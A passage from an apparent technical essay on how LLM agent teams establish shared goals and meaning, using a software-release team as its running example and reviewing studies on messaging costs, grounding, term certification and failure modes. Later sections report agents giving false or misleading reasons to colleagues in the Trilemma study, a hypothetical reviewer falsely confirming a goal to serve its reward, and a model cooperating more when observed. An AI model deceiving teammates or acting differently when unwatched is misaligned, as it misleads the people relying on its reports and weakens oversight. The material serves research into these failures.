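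Both messages arrive with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and then both agents act. With probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, the request arrives but the reply does not, and B acts alone. Otherwise the request gets lost and neither acts.

B could be more cautious and wait for A to acknowledge its reply. A would then act once it received the reply, and B once it received the acknowledgement. Both would act with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and A would act alone with probability 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.081.

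| Exchange | Both act | One acts alone | Neither acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | 0.810 | 0.090 (B) | 0.100 |
| Request, reply and acknowledgement | 0.729 | 0.081 (A) | 0.190 |
| Request and reply, three copies of each | 0.998 | 0.001 (B) | 0.001 |

The acknowledgement makes a mismatch slightly less likely, but only because the agents act less often. If at least one of them acts, the chance that only one does is 10% with or without the acknowledgement, and it would still be 10% after twenty more acknowledgements. As exchanges get longer, the overall probability of a mismatch approaches zero only because the probability that any agent acts does too.

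Sending three copies of each message works much better. All three get lost with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, so the chance of a mismatch falls to about 0.001, and both agents act 99.8% of the time. This holds only if the losses are independent. If the cost watcher has crashed, it will miss all three copies, and the builder would do better to keep resending the request until it gets an answer.

The order of the messages also determines which agent might act alone. The agent that receives the last message acts only after the other has already acted or decided to act. In this example, raising the spending limit without a release does little harm, but a release without a higher limit could cause customers' payments to fail. The builder should therefore receive the last message, as it does in the simple exchange. The more cautious exchange would lower the chance of success and allow the more harmful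 mismatch instead.

### Acting together at different times

The two generals have to attack at the same time, but much of the release team's work happens in sequence. The reviewer approves a version on Wednesday, and the builder releases it on Friday. Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) argue in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* that agents can act jointly in such cases without ever having common belief, which earlier theories of teamwork treated as necessary.

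In their counterexample, General Y finds an enemy camp but is too weak to defeat it alone. She knows that General Z will arrive at noon the next day, but she has to move on before then. As her training recommends, she sets traps to delay the enemy's retreat and leaves a soldier behind to tell Z about them. At 11:30 the next morning, Y receives a false report that Z has been captured and concludes that the plan has failed. Z arrives at noon, learns of the traps and attacks, and the traps stop the enemy's retreat. The generals defeat the enemy together, but they never have a common belief about what they are doing, because Z doesn't know there is an enemy until noon, and from 11:30 Y believes that Z will never come.

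When Y set the traps, she believed that Z would attack, and when Z attacked, he believed that Y had set the traps. Friedenberg and Halpern call this time-stamped common belief. Each agent has its own time, which can be a clock reading or the time of an event. At its own time, each agent believes φ, believes that all of them believe φ at their own times, and so on.

In a second version of the story, Y sets traps in two places at different times, so there is no single time at which to consider her beliefs. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore define action-stamped common belief. Eᵃφ means that every member of the group believes φ whenever it acts as part of the group's plan. Action-stamped common belief, Cᵃφ, holds if Eᵃφ, Eᵃ(Eᵃφ) and all further levels hold. An agent's beliefs between its actions do not matter. This suits software agents, which may stop running as soon as they finish their part.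 The reviewer may have no beliefs on Friday, but the builder can still act jointly with it if each had the right beliefs when it did its own part. The definition also extends to groups whose members change, such as firefighters who arrive at and leave a fire at different times.

Requiring common belief could make agents abandon useful work. Friedenberg and Halpern describe a rescue team that enters a collapsed building and adjusts the structure so that a robot can safely remove the roof. The team expects the robot in two to three hours, but it takes nearly eight to arrive. The commander then gives it the full plan and tells it that the team has done its part. A robot that required common belief would refuse to proceed, because the rescuers might have given up on it, and everyone would wait a week for heavier machinery. Action-stamped common belief requires only that, when the rescuers did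 their part, they expected the robot to do its part.

Friedenberg and Halpern also claim that action-stamped common belief is, in a sense, necessary and sufficient for joint behaviour. The result depends on the condition they propose for joint behaviour, which is that whenever an agent acts as part of the group, it believes that all members do their parts whenever they are supposed to. Two thieves who happen to rob the same bank at the same time, each disabling the half of the security system he knows about, do not meet this condition, because neither knows about the other. Friedenberg and Halpern prove that the condition holds throughout a model if and only if it is action-stamped common belief throughout the model that everyone does their part.

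The proof would work for any other belief too. If agents believe φ whenever they act, in every situation the model allows, then acting agents also believe φ in every situation they consider possible, and the higher levels follow. The first level is demanding because it must hold in every situation, including those that do not occur.

Lost messages still matter under this condition. In the builder's exchange with the cost watcher, the cost watcher acts before it knows whether its reply will arrive. If it takes the 10% risk seriously, it does not believe, in the strict sense used here, that the builder will act. Friedenberg and Halpern say that a general without prior training could improvise the same plan as long as message delivery is reliable. They accept that simultaneous actions still require common belief.

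Their condition also concerns what teammates will do, not what they want. The builder could meet it with a reviewer whose only goal was to close tickets, as long as each expected the other to do its part. The condition also omits the duty to report that comes with a joint persistent goal. It is therefore a condition for acting together, which a team could satisfy without sharing a goal.

### When a message is worth its cost

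Agents with a joint persistent goal must try to bring about mutual belief when the goal ends, but the theory does not require them to send a message if their teammates will find out anyway. Tambe gave STEAM a rule for deciding. Suppose an agent learns that a joint task is over. If it sends a message, the team pays the cost of the message, *c*. If it stays silent, there is a probability τ that its teammates do not know, in which case the team pays a penalty *M* for not stopping together. The team gets the same benefit from ending the task either way, so the agent should send the message if

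τ × *M* > *c*.

STEAM uses a similar rule to decide whether agents should go through request and confirm at the start of a task. If γ is the probability that the team lacks a joint commitment, and *J* is the penalty for starting without one, the exchange is worthwhile if γ × *J* > *c*. STEAM assumes γ is low if the same team has just finished a joint step and only one next step is available, and high if an agent has picked at random between equally good options, because its teammates may have picked differently.

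As an example of the first rule, suppose that sending a message uses 1 unit of the release team's resources and a day's work on a cancelled release wastes 50. The reviewer learns of the cancellation and thinks there is a 90% chance that the builder has seen it too. Then τ × *M* = 0.1 × 50 = 5, which is more than 1, so the reviewer should send the message. If the news were that a help page was finished, and the penalty only 5, the expected loss would be 0.5 and the reviewer should stay silent. Tambe's pilots behaved similarly. In good visibility they did not announce reaching a point on their route, but they did report enemy tanks, even though their teammates could probably see them.

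An agent may also be unsure whether the task is over. Let δ be the probability that it is, and *n* the penalty for a false alarm. The agent should announce the end of the task only if δ × τ × *M* > *c* + (1 − δ) × *n*. If the reviewer has found a flaw that has a 30% chance of ruling out a Friday release, and the penalty for a false alarm is 10, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 8, so the reviewer should not declare the release impossible. For such cases, STEAM provides a weaker message that reports a threat to the joint goal without ending it.

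These calculations assume that messages always arrive. Correcting for loss is easy, since a 10% chance of loss reduces the expected benefit of a single message by 10%. Finding good values for the other quantities is harder. STEAM uses only rough values (low, medium and high), takes the costs from its designers, and estimates τ by assuming that pilots in the same place see the same things. That assumption seems less safe for language models, because two agents that have read the same file may have noticed different things in it.

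Tambe compared three helicopter teams. The "balanced" team followed the rule, the "cautious" team always communicated, and the "reckless" team communicated only when the penalties were high. He varied conditions such as visibility and the cost of messages in an attack mission with four pilots. The balanced team completed the mission in all six conditions. It sent fewer messages when their cost was higher and more when visibility was poor. The cautious team also completed every mission, but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. With more than six pilots, its simulation could no longer run in real time. Under normal conditions, the reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position because nobody sent a necessary message.

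In a transport mission, the reckless team managed with only one or two messages, far fewer than the balanced team sent. But when Tambe made the transport helicopters arrive late at the meeting point, the reckless team failed to respond properly, while the balanced team's extra messages helped it cope. The experiments show that the rule could work in these missions, but not how close it came to the best possible policy.

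### Comparing communication policies

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) develops a model, COM-MTDP, to answer that question. The model specifies the possible states of the world, each agent's possible actions, messages and observations, and the probabilities of what happens next and what each agent observes. At each step, the agents make observations, choose messages, update their beliefs and act. The team then receives a single reward, which includes any penalty for sending messages. A policy determines which messages and actions an agent chooses given its beliefs, and the best policies maximise the team's expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, *T*.

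In this model, mutual belief is valuable only if it improves the reward. Pynadath and Tambe assume that messages arrive instantly and correctly, and that this is common knowledge. The coordinated-attack problem therefore does not arise, and the agents only have to decide which messages are worth sending.

Even so, finding the best policies can be extremely hard. The table shows the complexity of determining whether a team can achieve a given expected reward. A computer can solve problems in P in time that grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem. It can check a proposed solution to a problem in NP that quickly, and it can solve problems in PSPACE with a polynomial amount of memory. For problems in NEXP, even checking a solution may take exponential time. Each entry is "complete" for its class, meaning it is among the hardest problems in that class.

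| What the agents can observe | No messages, or messages with a cost | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent can observe the full state | P | P |
| The agents' combined observations reveal the state | NEXP | P |
| Even their combined observations may not reveal the state | NEXP | PSPACE |
| The agents observe nothing | NP | NP |

Free messages help so much because the agents lose nothing by reporting everything they see, so the team can plan like a single agent with all the sensors. Otherwise, each agent has to allow for everything the others might have seen. Messages between language-model agents aren't free, though, because they fill up an agent's limited context. Even the problems in P can be impractical to solve, because the time needed grows with the number of possible states of the world.

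Pynadath and Tambe therefore also considered the narrower decision of whether an agent should announce that the team has achieved a joint goal as soon as it learns this, or never. The locally optimal policy is to send the message if the team expects to lose at least as much from the teammates' not knowing as from sending it. Calculating the loss from their not knowing means summing over all possible histories and futures, which takes time that grows exponentially with *T*. STEAM makes the same comparison with single estimates for the probability and the penalty, so it can decide almost immediately but may be wrong.

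Pynadath and Tambe tested the policies on a mission with two helicopters. An escort destroys an enemy radar somewhere along the route, and a transport has to fly low and slowly until it knows the radar is gone. They varied the cost of a message and the transport's ability to observe the destruction for itself, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They calculated how much expected reward each policy lost compared with the locally optimal one. STEAM appears twice because they tried two settings for the penalty.

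| Policy | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never announce | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| Always announce (Jennings) | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| STEAM, low penalty | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium penalty | 0.083 | 0.587 |

Always announcing was worst when messages carried a high penalty and the transport could easily see for itself, and silence was worst in the opposite conditions. STEAM did much better on average, but tended to send too many messages when the penalty was high and the transport could see little. The averages weight every combination of settings equally, so the policies could rank differently in a particular application.

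In many of these combinations, the locally optimal policy sometimes sent no message even though the transport might not have seen the radar destroyed. In those cases, the team earned a higher expected reward by not ensuring mutual belief. For example, a message could save little time if it arrived when the transport had almost reached its destination.

Pynadath and Tambe also searched for the best policy when the escort could delay its message, rather than having to send it immediately or never. When the transport had a good chance of observing the destruction, the best policy was for the escort to wait one step and send the message only if the transport had not sped up. This improved on the locally optimal policy by an average of only 0.011, but the approach may be useful for software agents. A reviewer that has cleared the update could check whether the builder has started the release before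 interrupting it with a message.

The two pilots have the same reward function from the start, so these results measure the value of exchanging new information between agents that already share a goal. They do not show that the release team could skip confirmation on Monday, when the builder may have no other evidence of what the reviewer is trying to achieve.

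## Whether the agents mean the same thing and mean what they say

Agents may all confirm a goal and still not share one. Suppose that on Monday the builder proposes to ship the update safely by Friday, the reviewer and the cost watcher both reply "confirmed", and every message arrives. The agents may have understood the proposal differently, or one of them may have confirmed a goal that it does not hold.

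The word "safely" could easily cause the first problem. The builder has the test results in its context, and might call a release safe if it passes every test and the company can undo it within minutes. The reviewer's instructions list kinds of attack, so it might call a release safe only if no security finding is open. On Thursday a scan turns up a minor flaw that an attacker could exploit only with an employee's password. The builder prepares to release, the reviewer tries to stop it, and each has reason to think the other has broken Monday's agreement, even though both were honest.

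For the second problem, suppose the reviewer understands "safely" as the builder does, but its developer trained it with a reward for every flaw it reports. It therefore aims for a long list of findings, whether or not the update ever goes out. It still confirms the goal, because the builder might stop sending it code if it refused. The builder sees the same message in both cases, but defining "safely" would solve only the first problem.

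### Grounding

*Dialogue is the Plan* (İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) describes an agent that writes "Schedule it for 2 PM" and another that replies "Confirmed", although the two are assuming different time zones. The agents have skipped grounding, the process by which the parties to a conversation establish enough mutual knowledge for their current purpose. How much is enough depends on the purpose. The release team needs to know whether a minor flaw blocks the release, but it does not need a complete theory of safety.

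*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) describes the moves people use for this. An acknowledgement shows the listener is ready to go on. A clarification request asks what the speaker meant, a follow-up question builds on what the speaker said, and a repair corrects a misunderstanding. "Confirmed" is a bare acknowledgement, so it gives the builder almost no evidence of what the reviewer understood. If the reviewer had written "confirmed, and I will block the release while any finding is open", the builder could have objected on Monday.

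İnan and colleagues argue in a position paper that current agents tend to presume understanding instead of checking for it. One of the results they cite, that GPT-4 produced 60% fewer correct disambiguations than people, dates from 2023. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent test, in which Claude Sonnet received questions with several valid readings and decided whether to ask for clarification before answering. It made an average of 1.10 model calls per ambiguous question. Asking takes at least one extra call, so the model asked about at most one question in ten.

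But the same model asked often when a flight booking left out a detail such as the airline, averaging 2.93 calls. A missing detail is apparently easier to notice than a second meaning. "Safely" is the harder kind of case because nothing looks missing from the manager's instruction.

A separate agent can prompt the others to check whether they mean the same thing. In *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2026) added an "intervention agent" to groups of GPT-4o agents working on logic and weighing puzzles. It asked questions such as why the group thought a particular card was relevant. In the weighing task, when the group was prompted to modify the interventions, groups with the best-trained intervention agent reached an average of 8.3 points of common ground, compared with 3.9 to 5.8 for groups whose intervention agents were trained by five other methods. All the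 groups compared had an intervention agent, so these scores do not show how much adding one helps.

### Certifying terms

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing what two agents apply a term to. Asking each agent to define "safe" would only give them more words to interpret. The test could work as follows for the builder and the reviewer.

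1. A tester collects events that both agents can examine, such as descriptions of past releases, and gives each a fixed identifier.
2. For each release, each agent gives a verdict on whether "safe" applies: assent, dissent or neutral. A public ledger records the verdicts so that outsiders can check them.
3. The tester counts the releases on which both agents gave a definite verdict, *k*, and those on which one assented and the other dissented, *c*. Coverage is *k* divided by the number of releases on which at least one agent gave a definite verdict.
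4. The tester calculates an upper bound *u* on the true rate of contradiction. The term enters the certified vocabulary if *u* is no higher than a threshold τ and coverage is high enough.

The observed rate, p̂ = *c*/*k*, could be low by luck, so the protocol uses the Wilson bound, a standard formula that allows for the size of the sample:

*u* = [p̂ + *z*²/2*k* + *z*√(p̂(1 − p̂)/*k* + *z*²/4*k*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*k*)

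Here *z* depends on the chosen risk of error, δ, and is 1.645 when δ is 5%. Suppose both agents give definite verdicts on 100 releases and τ is 5%. "Safe" passes if they contradict each other once, which gives a bound of 4.4%, but fails if they do so twice, which gives 5.9%. Even if the agents never contradict each other, "safe" needs at least 52 such releases to pass.

Schoenegger and colleagues state as a theorem that a certified term's true contradiction rate is at most τ with probability at least 1 − δ. This claim is slightly too strong because the Wilson bound is an approximation. Two agents with a true rate just over 5% would have no contradictions in 52 releases about 7% of the time, since 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.07. An exact bound would require 59 releases.

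After certifying some terms, the agents use only those terms for decisions on which they must agree. Schoenegger and colleagues call this core-guarded reasoning. The bound on contradictions then applies to the agents' conclusions about each term, provided that new events resemble the tested ones. The bound is looser for whole decisions, because contradictions on different terms can add up. If a decision depends on three terms, each with a contradiction rate of 5%, the agents could differ on up to 15% of cases. The protocol also does not count neutral verdicts as contradictions, even when the difference matters to the release team, such as when the builder calls a release safe and the reviewer is undecided.

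In simulations, two agents used six colour terms, with τ at 5%. Schoenegger and colleagues varied how far the agents' usage differed.

| Difference in usage | Disagreement, all terms | Disagreement, certified terms | Average number of terms certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise only | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Moderate | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| High | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

The reduction from 40.7% to 1.8% is less impressive than it looks because the protocol certified nothing in 95 of the 100 runs with high divergence. The agents would have had no words left for making a joint decision. Certifying nothing is a useful warning to whoever runs the team, but it doesn't help the agents cooperate.

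In a small test with language models, Schoenegger and colleagues trained two versions of a three-billion-parameter model to moderate content by different standards. Of six terms, only "benign" and "sensitive" passed, while "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate" failed. Disagreement fell from 5.3% to 2.6% on 50 new cases, but two terms and 50 cases allow at most 100 comparisons, so the lower figure represents very few disagreements. The moderators also lost "harmful" and "escalate", the terms they would probably need most.

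If "safe" failed the test, the manager could replace it with a more specific phrase, such as "no open finding rated high", and test that. Schoenegger and colleagues also sketch a renegotiation in which the agent with fewer definite verdicts adopts the other's usage. The agents would then agree, but the usage they share may not be what the manager meant. Schoenegger and colleagues also note that the protocol certifies single terms, not combinations, so agents that agree on "high" and on "risk" may still differ on "high-risk". It also tests agents in pairs, so the release team would need three rounds. Because a model update can change an agent's usage, they recommend repeating the tests periodically.

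### A semantic layer for agent messages

Fleming and colleagues propose dealing with meaning in the communication protocol itself. Existing standards such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other, specify the form of a message: its sender, its recipient, and its type, such as a request or a status report. They do not check that the sender and receiver understand the content the same way. FIPA-ACL, a standard from 2002, let the sender name the vocabulary a message used but offered no way to reconcile two vocabularies.

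The proposal adds two layers on top of the web's transport protocols. The communication layer mostly generalises what MCP, A2A and similar standards already do, but the semantic layer is new. Before starting work, the agents' software would compare the schemas that each supports and lock one in. A schema is a machine-readable definition of a domain's concepts and required details. The software would check every later message against the chosen schema and send the sender a formal question about any undefined or ambiguous entry. A schema for releases might require an entry for the most serious open flaw that the team will accept, so the builder could not send "ship safely" without filling it in. The semantic layer would also provide voting procedures for large groups.

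Fleming and colleagues tested only how well a schema helps a model spot and resolve unclear requests. They designed the negotiation over schemas and the voting but did not test either. On questions with several readings, Claude Sonnet was right 35% of the time when it had to guess, 44% when it could choose to ask, and 52% with the schema procedure. On incomplete flight bookings, the figures were 0%, 67% and 72%.

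They then removed the list of possible values from the schema procedure. Accuracy on flights stayed at 72%, because the model could notice a missing airline without a list of airlines. On a sample of the questions, accuracy fell from 51% to 35%, hardly better than guessing. The schema therefore helped with ambiguity mainly when someone had already listed the possible readings. A manager who could list the readings of "safely" in advance would already be close to choosing one. The experiment also made getting a correct answer easier than it may be in a team, because a program with access to the right answers replied to every question. A teammate may not know the answer or may misunderstand the question.

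### Failures of goals, information and skill

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) bears on how much of the trouble in agent teams comes from misunderstood goals, because it used a task whose goal was hardly in doubt. Two agents had to find a path through a six-by-six maze. Each had a copy of the map with about half the cells hidden, and together the copies showed everything. The agents could talk in any way they liked, but had to agree on each move. Another model extracted the agreed route from the conversation, and a program compared it with the true maze. A route that reached the goal scored 1, and one that stopped short scored lower.

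Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models, both alone with both half-maps and paired with a copy of themselves, with 100 runs in each setting. Nearly all did reliably worse in pairs. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.88 with a copy of itself, while the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, which could solve such mazes alone, scored 0.39. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but the study shows that a model that does a task well alone may not do it well with a partner.

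One pair of Grok 3 agents failed because the first described cells by row and then column, and the second read them as column and then row. Both agents checked the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), but these are the same in either order, so the check did not reveal the mismatch. Similarly, the builder and the reviewer could agree that last month's data leak was unsafe and that a corrected spelling mistake was safe, and never discover that they disagree about minor flaws.

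Opening messages made a large difference. Typically, o3 began by stating its coordinate system, describing its map and asking about particular hidden cells, while GPT-4.1-mini suggested that each share what it could see near the start. When these two worked together, they scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did. Even a single opening message from o3 substantially improved the result when a weaker model then took over. Since o3 had seen only half the map, it could not simply have supplied the route. But it did describe its half accurately, so the gain may not come entirely from agreeing on terms.

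Studies of more realistic work leave the role of goals less clear. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of agent teams into 14 modes under three headings: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. Its final version derives these modes from a close analysis of 150 run records and applies them to more than 1,600 from seven systems. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives a share for each mode, which it says comes from its own agents' runs. The last column below is a rough judgement of what each mode involves.

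| Failure mode | Share | What it may involve |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | The goal, or how the agent read it |
| Drifting away from the task | 7.4% | The goal, or lost information |
| Not asking for clarification | 6.8% | Meaning |
| Acting against its own stated reasoning | 13.2% | Sincerity or skill |
| Losing the conversation history | 2.8% | Information |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | Information |
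| Withholding information | 0.8% | Information, perhaps sincerity |
| Repeating steps | 15.7% | Skill |
| Missing, incomplete or wrong verification | 17.3% | Skill |

The data are weaker evidence of conflicting goals than the heading "misalignment between agents" suggests. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026), which reanalyses 1,642 of the records, had to leave out 597 from one system because 95% of them showed no change of speaker, and another 30 because their system had only one agent. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) examined 242 records with the misalignment label and found 39 cases in which one agent had clearly failed to account for what another knew, believed or intended. Many of the others were faults in tool use or message format.

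The criteria were strict, since the record also had to show what the agent should have done instead. Of the 242 records, 217 came from a single system. Even the clear cases were not necessarily about goals. In one, both agents were trying to make the login work, but the supervising agent kept supplying account passwords when the other agent needed an access token.

The possible failure modes also depend on how a team is built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that several of Cemri and colleagues' modes, such as a reset conversation, require a shared process and do not arise when each agent has its own context. The paper's list of failure modes for teams with separate contexts includes distortion of a task's scope during delegation, which is closer to the release team's trouble with "safely".

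*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that debate a question over several rounds. It classified 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer and compared them with 500 successful ones. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of the debates in each group. But agents agreed too early in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones, and they kept to a mistaken framing of the problem in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones. All the agents presumably wanted the right answer, so these are mostly failures to correct one another. The mistaken framings still matter for certification, because agents that share a wrong reading would pass a test of whether they agree.

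### When a stated goal is credible

None of these checks on meaning protects against an agent that misstates its goal. Schoenegger and colleagues assume that agents answer their test honestly. They think current systems probably can't feign agreement, because an agent would have to recognise the test, answer consistently and switch back later. They suggest surprise tests as models improve.

Whether the builder should believe "confirmed" depends on how likely the reviewer would be to write it without having the goal. Let *p* be the probability, before any message, that the reviewer has the team's goal, and let *q* be the probability that a reviewer without the goal confirms anyway. If a reviewer with the goal always confirms, then after the message the probability that it has the goal is

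*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

With *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.1, the message raises the builder's confidence from 70% to 96%. If *q* = 1, the builder's confidence stays at 70%.

For an agent that chooses its messages for their effects, *q* depends on its interests. A reviewer that shares the builder's goal of a safe release by Friday does best to say so, because if it misdescribed its intentions, the builder would plan on a false assumption and both would lose. The reviewer that wants a long list of findings needs the builder to keep sending it code, so it also does best to say that it wants a safe release by Friday. Both reviewers send the same message, so the builder cannot tell them apart. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk because sending them does not itself reduce the sender's payoff.

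If the builder already has reason to think that its interests and the reviewer's coincide, it can believe what the reviewer says about details, such as how the reviewer reads "safely" or when it will finish. But the builder cannot establish that their interests coincide just by asking for confirmation, because a reviewer with other interests would give the same answer. This problem is more likely when the agents have different principals.

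A message is more informative if the sender would lose something by sending it falsely. The builder could ask the reviewer to agree that the harness will release the update at noon on Friday unless a finding rated high is open. A reviewer whose goal is to keep reviewing indefinitely would lose by agreeing. It could still delay the release by rating every finding high, so the manager would have to decide who controls the ratings.

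Language models may not choose their messages so strategically. A model trained to be honest might refuse to confirm a goal it lacks even if confirming would benefit it, which makes *q* low. Another might confirm out of habit, because people on teams usually agree to reasonable requests, which makes *q* high even though the model has nothing to gain. We can use the argument from interests to decide when to be suspicious, but we need experiments to find out how agents behave.

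### Agents torn between honesty, confidentiality and the task

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company in which personal agents assign four employees to two tasks. Alice and Carol are both data scientists, and each task needs one data scientist. The first task also involves Bob, whom both women want to avoid because he has harassed them. Their agents learn this from private messages, but the system prompt forbids them to reveal what their employees said in confidence. Both women are better prepared for the task with Bob than for the other one. A fifth agent acts for a manager, and the agent that chairs the discussion keeps asking any agent that declines a task what the actual obstacle is.

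Each agent therefore has four broad options. It can give a false or misleading reason, reveal the secret, decline to explain, or accept the task with Bob. The last two are honest and keep the secret. But declining to explain blocks the assignment unless the other agent gives way, and accepting the task means giving up what the employee wants.

Taraz and colleagues ran seven open-weight models ten times each, which gave 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol. The agents all had the common task of staffing the project, and nobody had told them to deceive. Of the 135 agents that tried to avoid Bob, 41 made false claims and another 66 misled the others with true statements, for example by presenting a minor consideration as the real reason. The remaining 28 did not deceive anyone. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both tasks properly staffed.

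Instructions about confidentiality made the agents reveal less but deceive more. With no mention of confidentiality, 71% revealed that their employee wanted to avoid Bob. The standard instruction reduced this to 29%, and a stronger one to 1%. Meanwhile, the share that deceived rose from 62% to about 80%. In a further test with five models, about 30 of 100 agents made false claims whether or not they were instructed never to lie.

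The deception would be hard to catch from the messages alone. Only 8 of the 41 agents that made false claims invented something outright, and most drew a false conclusion from real facts, such as past projects. Asking the agents whether they were being honest would not help much either. Twenty of the 41 acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false before making it, but 18 of those then found reasons to dismiss the doubt, some concluding that the claim was not a lie.

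Two closed models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, made false claims less often, in 4 and 2 of 20 cases respectively. But when Taraz and colleagues offered a ready-made excuse, a meeting that the agent could easily have moved, GPT-5.6 Sol used it in 8 of 10 runs, so a model that seems honest in one test may not be in another. The runs show that agents' stated reasons can be unreliable when their principals' private wishes conflict. However, all the runs use one scenario, built so that no choice satisfies every demand, so the rates do not predict how often agents deceive in ordinary work.

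### Testing, common origin and inspection

The team's developer can test the agents' behaviour instead of relying on their statements, but different motives can produce the same behaviour. The reviewer might help the builder because it wants the release, expects help in return, or values helping. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) suggests changing one condition at a time so that the possible motives predict different choices. If the reviewer helps only when the builder will find out, it is probably acting for its reputation. If it stops helping when their goals diverge, it was probably helping because they had the same goal.

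In one simulation, models earn credits, pay for their own upkeep and choose how to divide tasks and pay with another model. GPT-5.6 Sol became more generous when future partners would see its choices. Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every partner, and making its choices public made little difference. The two could look equally cooperative in public, but a developer would have more reason to worry about how GPT-5.6 Sol behaves when nobody is watching. The models' written reasoning often did not reveal these differences, particularly for GPT-5.6 Sol, for which only summaries of the reasoning were available.

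Perrault and Wilder warn that small changes in framing can dramatically alter the models' behaviour, so results from one setting may not hold in another. The models also sometimes recognised the test, and GLM 5.3 referred to the situation as a test or simulation in 19% of sampled responses under ordinary conditions.

Another possible reason for trust is that the agents are copies of one model. Copies probably interpret many words similarly and have similar dispositions, but the evidence for relying on this is poor. The two Grok 3 agents that confused rows and columns were copies. Every run in Taraz and colleagues' experiment used a single model for all five agents, so the agents that misled others were deceiving copies of themselves. Schoenegger and colleagues point out that different system prompts alone can make copies use a term differently. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, teams built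 from one model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but failed to correct mistakes more often, perhaps because copies overlook the same things.

A model may not treat its copies consistently. Perrault and Wilder told GPT-5.6 Sol that its partner was an exact duplicate with the same context, and called the duplicate either a "continuation" or a "fork". The model often accepted its own shutdown in return for the duplicate receiving 10,000 credits when the duplicate was called a continuation, but almost never when it was called a fork.

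Agents could in principle inspect each other instead of trusting a common origin. Perrault and Wilder mention Tennenholtz's idea of program equilibrium, in which players choose programs that can read one another's code. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In a single round, each does better to defect whatever the other does. But suppose each can submit this program: "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". If both submit it, both get 3 without relying on promises, because each program can check the other's code. A player that submits anything different faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither gains by changing.

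The release agents could not use this program as it stands. The builder and the reviewer have different instructions, so a test for identical code and context would fail even if both were perfectly cooperative. A more flexible program would have to predict what the other agent will do from its weights, the billions of numbers that determine a model's output. Nobody can reliably do this for a large language model, and the companies that own closed models do not publish the weights. Similarity alone did not consistently increase cooperation in Perrault and Wilder's experiment. They told the models that scores would be averaged over many simulated runs, which should favour cooperation with predictable copies. Claude Fable 5.1 came to favour its copies over other partners, but GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became less cooperative.

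The harness makes a weaker form of inspection practical. It can show the builder the reviewer's instructions, tools and permissions, and confirm that nobody has changed them since Monday. The builder would then know the reviewer's written goal without relying on the reviewer's own account. This would reveal an instruction to maximise findings, but not whether training had given the reviewer a preference for findings.

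## Keeping the goal current while the work goes on

By Monday evening the release agents have agreed on a goal and on what "safely" means. During the next four days of work, the manager may change the goal and an agent may drift from it. Some of these changes are useful, so the team has to work out which ones before it corrects anything.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose that on Thursday the builder prepares to release the update to one customer in a hundred instead of to everyone. There are four possible explanations:

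- The builder has refined the goal. It added a small trial as a step towards a full release on Friday.
- The manager has revised the goal, and now wants only a trial this week.
- The builder has drifted. After days of failing tests, it is trying to get something out by Friday, and a trial is the easiest way to do that.
- The builder is working from an outdated version. The manager asked for a trial on Tuesday and went back to a full release on Wednesday, but only Tuesday's message is in the builder's context.

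The builder does the same thing in every case, so the action alone doesn't show which explanation is right. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about attacks on agents. An instruction to delete a file may be ordinary tidying or sabotage, depending on who gave it and what the agent is supposed to be doing. The paper proposes checking, among other things, whether the agent is pursuing an authorised objective, whether each action serves that objective, and whether the instructions it follows come from an authenticated source.

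A refinement should depend on the goal it serves. To check this, the developer could tell the builder, in a test copy of the project, that the update is already live for every customer. The builder should then abandon the trial if it was only a step towards a full release. A builder that carries on is treating the trial as a goal in its own right.

If a revision is authorised, the developer should be able to trace the new goal to a message from the manager, or from someone the manager has delegated the decision to. A customer's ticket asking for an early trial would not count, nor would a suggestion from the reviewer.

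If there is no such message, the developer can check which version of the goal is in the builder's context. If it is Tuesday's, the builder may simply be out of date, and should prepare the full release once it receives the current version. If the current version was there all along, or the builder acknowledges it and continues with the trial, drift is more likely. The developer has to check the context before anyone sends a reminder, because a reminder may correct either problem.

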